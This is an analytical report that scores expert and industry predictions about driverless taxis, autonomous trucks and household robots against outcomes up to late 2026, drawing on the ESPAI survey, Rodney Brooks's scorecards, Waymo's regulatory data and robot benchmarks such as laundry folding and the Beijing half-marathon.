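ESPAI adds almost nothing specific to robotics or vision. Respondents in 2016 named 42 areas, including these two, but AI Impacts separates only those who named machine learning as a whole (a median wait of 32 years) from those who named something narrower (44 years). With fewer than three answers per area on average, a separate figure for robotics would mean little. The gap between the two groups is also odd, because machines that matched people across all of machine learning would presumably match them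 in its branches too.

That leaves Dollar and Legault as the only identified respondents who answered about robots. Dollar's answer for grasping is among the three lowest in the poll, which fits the view that hands are unusually difficult. But the other two low answers are for training people by computer and explaining things to them, and neither task requires a body. Both men saw progress accelerate, so a constant rate probably misrepresents what they had observed.

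## How did expert predictions about self-driving vehicles turn out?

Predictions about driverless cars are easier to judge than claims that robotic grasping has come 1% or 5% of the way to human ability, which nobody can check. Most driverless-car predictions name a year, and California's regulators publish counts of rides, collisions and calls for human help. Probably no other physical task has as full a record of what people expected and what happened.

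### Three races

In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best of the 15 starters, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile DARPA race in the desert, and Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a closed air base laid out like a town, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules around one another and around cars driven by people. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course of about 60 miles, and Carnegie Mellon won.

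The longest distance driven by any vehicle grew eighteenfold between the first two races, and two years later vehicles were handling junctions and other traffic. It was natural to think that public roads came next. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in January 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

All three races were demonstrations, though. They had no pedestrians or cyclists, and a team needed only one good run. The 2007 race was a success because six of the 11 cars finished the 60-mile course, but a taxi company could not operate with that failure rate.

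### The dates people gave

Carmakers had been promising driverless cars since long before the races. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) includes a list of these promises from Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised autonomous vehicles by 1960. It promised them again at the 1964 fair, and in 2010 it promised them for 2030.

The table lists some of the best-known predictions from 2012 to 2019. It separates those made by people whose companies were building or selling self-driving cars from those made by researchers who were not selling them.

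| Side | Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | No public driverless service by 2017 |
| Industry | Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence at 16 | In 2019 Waymo had a few driverless cars in one Arizona suburb |
| Industry | Ford, 2016 | Driverless ride-hailing cars in high volume in 2021 | None, and Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
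| Industry | Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | A million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020 | None |
| Research | AI researchers in ESPAI, 2016 | An even chance by 2027 that machines can replace truck drivers | Not yet due, but driverless trucks are still few |
| Research | Rodney Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028 | Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026 |

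When Musk made his prediction, Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee promised to eat every such taxi on the road at the deadline, but there were none.

These examples are famous partly because they failed, so they can't show how often the industry was wrong. Brooks has a better sample because in 2017 he copied industry leaders' predictions from a website that collected them, before anyone knew how they would turn out. At the start of 2022 he counted 23 predictions, of which 17 had named a date up to 2021, and none had come true. One was Audi's promise of full autonomy by 2017. Brooks's January 2026 scorecard lists 20 predictions. Eighteen had fallen due, and he still counted none as fulfilled, even late.

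Brooks is a strict judge, and he had staked his reputation on these forecasters being wrong. But even a more lenient judge could hardly have counted the 17 predictions due by 2021 as correct, because the only driverless service Brooks had to consider then was Waymo's small one in Chandler, Arizona.

Ignorance of the technology does not explain the errors, since Urmson had been the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007 and few people knew more about driverless cars. Not everyone in the industry was as optimistic. Gill Pratt, a roboticist who ran Toyota's research institute, told a trade show in January 2017 that nobody was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere in any conditions. But companies that were raising money and hiring engineers had good reason to announce an early date, and each announcement pressured their rivals to match it.

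The ESPAI respondents had no such reason, and most had no special knowledge of cars either. Their date was still six to ten years later than the executives' dates in the table, and in the 2023 round it moved even later, to about 2035.

### Why driving well on average was not enough

Most driving is routine, and self-driving cars could handle that part fairly early. They have trouble with situations that are each very rare but together quite common. Brooks blames this "long tail" for years of delay.

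Suppose there are 500 kinds of difficult situation, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a car meets each kind once every 100,000 miles on average. The car will then meet a difficult situation about every 200 miles. If its engineers solve one kind completely, the rate falls by 0.2%. To reduce it to one every 20,000 miles, they have to solve 495 of the 500 kinds. They also have to find each kind first, and a test car must drive an average of 100,000 miles to meet any particular one.

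If a self-driving car fails once every 200 miles, the failure is only a nuisance when an attentive person at the wheel can take over for a few seconds. Such a car can give a journalist a flawless hour-long ride. Without a driver, the car has to detect that it has misinterpreted the scene, move somewhere safe and find a way out. Detecting the mistake is often the hardest step, because the software may assign high confidence to a wrong interpretation.

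Brooks met such a case on the steep San Francisco street outside his house. A delivery driver was moving a nine-foot load onto the back of a large truck, and the load stuck out past the truck's side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze through the gap. Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed up. It tried twice more before turning around, which he thinks it did with remote help. He believes any human driver would have seen what was going on and picked another route.

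Safety is also slow to prove. Brooks puts deaths on American roads at about 35,000 a year. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so that is roughly one death per 90 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be

P = e^(−n / 90,000,000)

A fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident, from deaths alone, that it was safer than people. If there were one death, it would need about 430 million miles in total. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls robotaxis from US highways*, nearly 18 years after the project began. Minor crashes and injuries are more frequent, so safety can be judged from them sooner, but an executive who promised safe driverless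 cars for 2020 had no road record that could support the claim.

### Scoring Brooks

Brooks used three labels for the predictions he published on 1 January 2018. NET ("no earlier than") means the event will not happen before the given year, and BY means it will happen by that year. NIML ("not in my lifetime") means it will not happen before 2050, which begins just after his 95th birthday. When he gave both a NET and a BY year, he was predicting that the event would happen between them.

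Brooks's list also covers flying and electric cars, but these are the predictions about driverless vehicles whose outcomes are known or nearly known. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks judged the ones for 2027 and 2028 early because he saw no way the events could happen sooner.

| Event | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Right |
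| Such a lane with closer spacing and higher speeds | NET 2024 | Right |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Right, unless Chandler counts |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | NET 2025 | Right |
| Driverless package delivery in a small part of a major US city | NET 2023 | Right, by his account |
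| A profitable garage in which cars park themselves | NET 2023 | Right, by his account |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | First date almost certainly right, second in doubt |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | NET 2032 | Wrong on the ordinary reading |

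Brooks's apparent score of eight correct "no earlier than" dates out of nine overstates his foresight, because hardly anyone tried to bring about the special lanes, the self-parking garage or the city ban. An American consortium had worked on automated highways in 1997, and Brooks still thinks that special lanes and garages could have put some driverless cars into use within a few years, but that the dream of a car that drives itself everywhere drew everyone away from them. In 2022 he asked whether he deserved credit for predicting the absence of things nobody was working on, and he deserves little.

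Brooks's predictions about taxis are a fairer test, because companies spent billions of dollars trying to launch driverless taxis sooner than he expected. He was right that they would not reach ten cities before 2025, since Waymo began that year in three. To reach 50 cities sooner than he predicted, Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 metropolitan areas during 2027. Whether he was right about the first taxi service is less clear. In 2019, more than a year before his date, Waymo began running cars with no human driver inside in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Brooks did not count this service because the cars were in constant contact with staff, rescue vehicles sometimes brought a human driver, and the number of rides was tiny.

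Brooks's prediction in the last row matters most. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years before the date he had predicted. He did not accept that he had been wrong, because people were helping the cars remotely.

### Is a taxi driverless if someone can advise it?

Brooks argues that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that operated without human help, whether from someone in the car, in a vehicle following it or in an office. By that standard, Waymo has not delivered what the industry promised. He counts three groups of people who help its cars. Customer agents talk to passengers, and remote staff give the cars instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

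Engineers usually grade automation on a scale from the standards body SAE. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within a limited area and range of conditions, and never needs a person to take over. Brooks says a car that calls for human advice falls somewhat short of that. But Waymo's staff advise the car remotely and don't steer or brake, so the car still does the driving and has to keep everyone safe while it waits for an answer.

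How often the cars need help also matters, because a company that employs one helper per car saves no labor. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the cars were believed to need instructions "every few miles". Waymo told California's regulator that from July to September 2026 its remote team helped at 161,824 stops over 33.3 million miles, or one stop every 206 miles and one for every 25 rides (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The count may leave out advice given to moving cars, but that advice would have to be dozens of times as common as the recorded stops for "every few miles" to be right.

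Those stops come to about 1,760 a day, and Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the average car needed help less than once a day. If each stop took a helper five minutes, about six helpers on duty at a time could handle the average load.

The worst days give Brooks a stronger argument than the average does. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that this was safe. The cars all relied on the same staff, a common point of failure that human drivers don't have. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stationary Waymos blocked junctions until the company suspended the service.

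Remote assistance adds cost and is a weakness, but a taxi that uses it is still driverless. Brooks now counts Waymo-style services towards his prediction about 50 cities. By the same standard, they should count in San Francisco too, which would mean he was wrong by about eight years. His better defence is that the prediction required pick-up and drop-off anywhere, as with Uber. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car chose where to collect him and rarely stopped right at his house. But passengers may consider a half-block walk too small a difference to excuse an eight-year error.

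### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, does not publish a full breakdown of its fleet. The first column below comes from estimates of August 2025 that Brooks quotes, and the second from Bloomberg's estimates of September 2026, as relayed by Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*

| Area | Cars, August 2025 | Cars, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
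| San Francisco | 800 | over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 500 | over 900 |
| Phoenix | 400 | over 500 |
| Austin | 100 | over 300 |
| Atlanta | 36 | over 200 |
| Miami | – | over 200 |

Smaller fleets in places such as Nashville, Dallas, Orlando and Houston bring the 2026 total to at least 3,600 vehicles, about twice as many as a year earlier. Waymo opened service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, which brought the number of cities to 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives 15 metropolitan areas in November.

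Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The company was aiming for a million a week in 2026. Growth has slowed in California, its biggest market, where the 1.53 million rides in September were 50% more than a year earlier. Hubbard also found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in the state that quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Waymo earns nothing on those miles, and its cars need remote help on them too.

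No rival comes close. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the early leader in San Francisco, but one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and disbanded it a year later. Amazon's Zoox runs a small service in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company would have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year, but in November he said it would only double its original fleet of 30. When Brooks reviewed Tesla's service in January 2026, its taxis still carried an employee on paid trips.

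Waymo's cars probably crash less often than human drivers on city streets, though it is hard to say by how much. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which doesn't sell cars, used federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the institute's researchers warned that the comparison is difficult, because people and driverless-car companies report crashes under different rules. California's regulator counts even slight contact as a collision, and by that measure Waymo had 201 collisions from July to September 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, its lowest rate in the seven quarters published in this form.

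### Off the freeways, twice

Waymo began taking passengers onto freeways in late 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) recounts one passenger's post that his car had "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. In June the company told federal regulators about more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed sections.

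Earlier in May, Waymo had also recalled about 3,800 cars because a software fault let some of them drive onto flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Such a recall usually means a software update, and the cars stay in service.

Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, and other cities followed. The company said its update included "advanced scene recognition" for construction zones. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

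On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in its other markets, where the order did not apply. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the fault. City services continue, as do freeway tests with a person at the wheel.

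Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, one because its robotaxis had driven into closed freeway lanes and one over how they handle junctions where a person is directing traffic. The second recall followed a collision involving an officer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo said it was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem.

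Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they barely appear in its crash statistics. A car can have an excellent average record while it keeps making one dangerous kind of mistake. Construction workers on foot next to fast traffic have little protection when a car misreads the cones. The engineers knew about this problem and had more than two months to work on it, but did not solve it. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who thinks the cars are safer than human drivers, says that they can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon, says in the same report that the freeway suspension hurts the airport trade, which he considers a huge part of the business.

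### Trucks

Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, describes the industry of the early 2020s as full of failed start-ups and sees "signs of life" only now. Long-distance trucking looks easier to automate than city driving because trucks mostly follow known highway routes with few pedestrians, but a heavy truck takes a long way to stop, and it can't simply wait in its lane when its software can't interpret the situation.

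The leading American driverless truck company is Aurora, whose chief executive, Chris Urmson, hoped in 2015 that his son would not need a licence. Its trucks haul freight for paying customers with nobody at the wheel. In October 2026 Aurora expected to have 200 of these trucks operating by the end of the year, and it has forecast 30,000 by 2030, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. To meet that forecast, the fleet would have to multiply by about three and a half every year for four years.

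Aurora has orders, including 500 trucks for the carrier Charger Logistics. It has also won a federal exemption from the rule that drivers must set out warning triangles behind a stopped truck, which is hard for a driverless truck to follow. An association of independent truckers and several safety groups opposed the exemption.

Aurora's financial results are less impressive, with revenue of $3 million and a loss of $234 million for July to September, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). Its finance chief expects sales to reach an annual rate of $80 million by the end of 2026, nearly seven times the third-quarter rate, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes*. Its competitor Kodiak plans to start driverless runs between Dallas and Houston for IKEA by the end of the year.

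In 2016, ESPAI respondents gave the truck-driver milestone an even chance by 2027. It requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better. Aurora loses 78 times what it earns, so it has not shown that its trucks are cheaper, although much of that money goes into development. In addition, its trucks work on highways, while many truck drivers deliver in towns or help to unload. The 2027 date will probably turn out too early, perhaps by several years. That would not make it a bad forecast, since the respondents also gave the milestone an even chance of coming later. The 2023 respondents' date of about 2035 looks more plausible.

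### The next test

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its LEAP panel what share of American ride-hailing trips Level 4 vehicles will provide. The institute put the share at 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, counting only Waymo. The experts' median forecasts are 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030.

Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains how Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, reached lower figures. He started from evidence that driverless rides were doubling every year, then considered factories, investment and regulation. His forecasts of about 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030 match annual doubling from 0.27% in 2024. The experts' medians imply that the share triples every year until 2027, then grows by only about 40% a year. Mayland suspects that the experts expect cars to spread as fast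 as AI improves and give too little weight to the work of expanding city by city.

Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in autumn 2024. If that was 0.27% of the market, and the market stays the same size, each forecast can be converted into a number of rides.

| | Share of US ride-hailing trips | Driverless rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.27% | 150,000 |
| Waymo in 2026 | about 0.9% | 500,000 |
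| Mayland, 2027 | 2.2% | 1.2 million |
| LEAP experts, 2027 | 7.3% | 4.1 million |
| Mayland, 2030 | 17.3% | 9.6 million |
| LEAP experts, 2030 | 20% | 11 million |

The experts' figure for 2027 would require about eight times as many rides as Waymo reported in 2026, so it is very likely too high. Their figure for 2030 is more plausible, because it requires little more than the annual doubling that Mayland assumes. But that pace would be hard to sustain for six years, and rides in California grew by only half in the year to September 2026.

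Mayland thought he might prove too optimistic if an accident led to a regulatory backlash. A single year without growth would cut his 2030 forecast from 17.3% to about 8.7%.

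## Which predictions about robots have come due, and were they right?

The researchers who predicted for ESPAI in 2016 when AI would drive trucks also predicted when robots would do three physical tasks: fold laundry, assemble LEGO and run a road race. The predicted dates for laundry and LEGO have passed. The race was predicted for 2028, but robots ran so fast in 2026 that it is hard to argue that they haven't reached the milestone.

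Grace and colleagues collected these forecasts in May and June 2016. Only 28 to 35 people answered about each task, so replacing a few of them could have changed any of the dates by years.

| Task | Even chance by | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Early 2022 | Good folds, but much slower than a person's | Partly met |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Late 2024 | No sign of a robot that can build whatever set it gets | Unmet |
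| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | Early 2028 | A half-marathon at 11 min 57 s per 5 km | Met in all but name |

### The race

This milestone requires a two-legged robot to beat "the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". That looked a long way off in April 2025, when 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished, according to *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026). Operators guided the robots for the whole race, and most could hardly move without them, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (China Today, 2026). The winner took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, a slow jogging pace of about 38 minutes per 5 km.

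More than 100 teams entered the next race, on 19 April 2026. A robot from the smartphone maker Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, steering itself (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026). Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds in Lisbon the month before. The Beijing course had 22 turns and slopes of up to 8% (Belt and Road Portal, 2026).

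The organisers' account gives no 5 km time, but the winner averaged 11 minutes 57 seconds per 5 km, while the fastest people need about 12 minutes 50 seconds on the road. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports that a robot ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds at a robot games in a Beijing skating hall in August, against a human record of 43.03. The same model later ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). ESPAI respondents only had to say when a leading laboratory could do the task within a year of trying. Laboratories that can beat the human records at 400 metres and 21 km could surely do so at 5 km.

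There are still reasons to doubt that the race met the milestone. The robots didn't race people directly, because they ran in separate lanes and started 30 seconds apart, each followed by a judge in a golf cart (the rules are in Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026)). Flash also hit a railing near the end, and people had to help it up, according to Macao News' *Shenzhen’s Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon*. People remotely controlled about 60% of the robots, including the one that ran the fastest time, 48 minutes 19 seconds. The rules multiply a remotely controlled robot's time by 1.2, which raised it to 57 minutes 59 seconds. The milestone's wording doesn't rule out remote control or human help, but people answering a survey about AI presumably didn't have either in mind.

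The times come from the organisers and Chinese state media, who have an industry to promote, but foreign news agencies also covered the April race. If the times are right, robots reached the milestone about ten years after the survey, compared with a combined forecast of 11.8 years. The respondents did well, perhaps with some luck. Honor's test engineer says the robot's design drew on the study of elite athletes, and singles out its 95 cm legs and liquid cooling. Few machine-learning researchers know much about leg design or cooling. Extrapolating from the 2025 race would have given a date well after 2028.

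### Laundry

The laundry robot has to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Robots can now fold many garments as well as that employee. In a July 2026 test by the company Sunday, its home robot folded over 99% of garments by itself. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI of what robots could do by February, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that the company Physical Intelligence claims 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, but only 75% with harder items such as jeans.

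The problem with laundry-folding robots is that they are slow. On simple items, robots from Physical Intelligence and its competitor Figure take about five times as long as a person. Physical Intelligence's robot takes at least ten times as long to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long to fold a T-shirt that starts inside out. A practised shop worker is also much faster than DYNA Robotics' robot, which folds about 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and Sunday's robot, which took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment.

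Robots' most impressive speeds are with flat, uniform things. Rivière and Denain say DYNA's robot folded napkins at about 60% of human speed in a 24-hour run, completing more than 850 with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. That is about one napkin every 1 minute 42 seconds. If this is 60% of human speed, a person would need about a minute per napkin, so either the fold was elaborate or the comparison overstates the robot's speed.

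So robots have met half the criterion, nearly five years after respondents gave the whole of it an even chance.

### LEGO

The LEGO robot has to assemble "any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", without specialised hardware. Survey respondents were told, for context, that researchers had just got a robot to join single large LEGO pieces.

Rivière and Denain assessed how well robots can assemble flat-pack furniture, which, like building with LEGO, requires following a plan and fitting varied parts together. They did not assess LEGO itself. The best attempt they found was a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that holds planks in position while a person drives in all the screws. It works with only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles.

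LEGO is easier to assemble than furniture in some ways, because the parts are standard, the robot needs no tools, and it can pull off a misplaced brick and try again. But a set may have hundreds of small pieces, and the robot has to press each one into place without knocking off its neighbours. The prediction also covers "any" set, so a robot that has practised on only one model would not meet it.

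The LEGO milestone has almost certainly not been met. But the lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence here than it would be for laundry, because several companies are competing to sell laundry robots, while hardly anyone has a commercial reason to spend a year teaching a robot to build LEGO.

### Scoring the whole list

The three robot tasks were on a list of 32 milestones, most of them for software. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He used the answers of respondents who had given the years by which each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Because "feasible" allowed a laboratory a year to do the work, he used their probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. When that date fell between two of the years they gave, he used the lower probability. He counted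 a milestone as met only if someone had publicly achieved it.

Levermore then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. He estimated that they had expected about nine milestones to be met, and he judged that ten had been, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. His original post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gave 0.19, but he raised the figure after readers changed his mind about two milestones, one on the computer game StarCraft and one on programs that explain their own moves.

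Levermore also tested whether the respondents had been too hopeful or too cautious overall. Their score would have worsened from 0.21 to about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected each to come 1.5 times sooner, so they judged the overall pace well.

The experts were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who guessed that nine of the 32 milestones would be met, and so gave each of the 32 a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts. Levermore judges the experts more favorably because their score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled their forecasts randomly among the milestones. But shuffling is an easy baseline to beat, because it attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks. Levermore also rounded down, which counted slightly against the respondents.

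In 2023 Levermore marked all three robot milestones as unmet. He thought that robotics and game playing had moved more slowly than respondents expected, and writing and coding faster. Even so, the three robot forecasts averaged only 0.09 on his figures, because respondents had given the LEGO and race milestones a 10% chance of being met by then. The test is harder now. The table applies his method to late 2026, but with probabilities interpolated linearly between the dates instead of rounded down.

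| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance by late 2026 | Met? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2, 5.5, 10 | 86% | No | 0.74 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5, 10, 15 | 46% | No | 0.21 |
| Win the 5 km race | 5, 10, 20 | 46% | Yes | 0.29 |

The average is 0.41, much worse than answering 50% every time. Laundry, about which respondents were very confident, accounts for most of the error. If a judge ignored speed and counted laundry as met, the average would be 0.17, which is better than Levermore's figure for the whole list. With only three tasks, one ruling about how fast a robot must fold a shirt determines whether the experts score well or badly.

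### How far robots had got by 2026

Rivière and Denain placed each of 14 tasks on a five-level scale instead of giving a simple yes or no. They judged each task by the robot that did it best and excluded robots that follow a script or rely on teleoperation.

| Level | What it means | Tasks at this level in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
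| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown separate skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills with reasonable reliability | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom, sorting packages |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, in a limited area or for a limited purpose | Delivering food, transporting a person inside a building |
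| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking items in a warehouse, navigating underwater |

Warehouse picking was the only task at the top level that involved handling objects. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that it is over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm, handles items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and alerts a person when it can't manage one. But it can barely move from its spot and works in an area closed to people. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, once an employee has moved it into place. In both cases the owner can arrange the building to suit the robot.

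None of the six household tasks had progressed beyond "validated in lab". Physical Intelligence's bedroom-tidying robot learned from data gathered in about 104 homes. It can make beds and put clothes in a laundry basket in homes it has never seen, but it often fails on the first try. Cooking was furthest behind. A robot called Zippy grills meat for professional chefs at about 60% of human speed, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. No general-purpose robot had made a pasta dish or a salad.

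The definitions of the tasks affect the ratings. To pass at cooking, a robot must also learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations each. Rivière and Denain say they placed cooking at the lowest level because of this requirement. The warehouse robots did not have to learn anything comparable.

At least one rating, the one for laundry, is now out of date. In February it was only "validated in lab" because no company had commercially deployed a robot for the full range of basic clothes. DYNA's robots had already folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, but towels are all alike. Since February, Weave has delivered folding robots to households in California and Sunday has tested its robot in 20 homes. That fits the definition of a pilot deployment, although Weave's staff still take over the robot's arms for some garments.

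One specialist also expected too little of robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he chose tasks he thought would force engineers to go beyond cameras and simple grippers. Turning a key and spreading peanut butter, for example, seemed to need a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots did both within months using vision alone, and he admits that he "wildly underestimated" such machines. He was wrong about how soon robots could demonstrate these tasks, but the robots are still far from useful in a home, since Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on the challenges at about 52%.

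*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks. This average depends heavily on which tasks are included. The best robots would fail about 5% of the time if the list contained only T-shirt tasks, and close to 100% if it contained only pasta dishes. The *AI Index Report* describes AI's move into physical spaces as "still early", which agrees with Rivière and Denain's ratings for the home.

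### Brooks's four robot predictions

Rodney Brooks's January 2018 list of predictions includes four tasks for robots in ordinary surroundings. As with his predictions about cars, most of the dates are "no earlier than" a given year. He reviewed them in January 2026 and again in July, when he ruled early on two of the 2028 dates.

| What the robot does | Brooks's dates | State of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
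| Gets around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | Right about the demonstration, products still open |
| Gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| Carries a package from the vehicle to just inside the front door | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployment 2028 | Right about the demonstration, almost certainly right about deployment |
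| Has dexterous hands that are generally available | No earlier than 2030, but by 2040 | Open |

Brooks has made no clear mistake so far, but he grades his own predictions. Of the four, only the one about hands has a final date, so the other three can't be proved too optimistic.

In July Brooks wrote that the two home products he had predicted for no earlier than 2030 and 2035 were "in real danger" because nobody had shown even a laboratory version. A delay makes a "no earlier than" prediction more likely to be right, so he evidently also treats these dates as rough guesses about when the products will arrive, and by that standard he now expects to have been too optimistic. Similarly, he counts his prediction about elderly care as correct but admits he was "way too optimistic" in 2018 about how much research would get funding.

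Brooks was right that robots for elderly care would not come soon, but he deserves little credit because, as with the special lanes for driverless cars, hardly anyone was trying to prove him wrong. By his own account, little of the basic research has been done. A care robot has to be strong enough to hold a person up, but a heavy robot is dangerous if it falls. Brooks noted in January that many manufacturers are choosing lightweight humanoids, which are safer to be near but too weak for the job.

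Brooks's doubts about household robots face more opposition. China alone invested 73.5 billion yuan ($10.8 billion) in robotics and related AI in 2025, according to Macao News. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid robot company who expects humanoid robots in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. The two biggest suppliers of general-purpose robots each shipped somewhat more than 5,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia quoted by the Associated Press. Brooks looks far more likely to be right than the executive, though neither prediction has come due.

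Brooks also decides which robots count toward his predictions. For the home prediction, he excludes Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum cleaner because they can't handle a step, though they find their way around impressively. That is fair, because the step is in his original wording. He also excludes small four-legged robots because he considers them unsafe around children. His original wording doesn't rule them out, although excluding them is sensible if the aim is a useful home robot. Sunday's robot has since folded clothes in 20 homes, but that doesn't show that it could get around almost any home, steps included.

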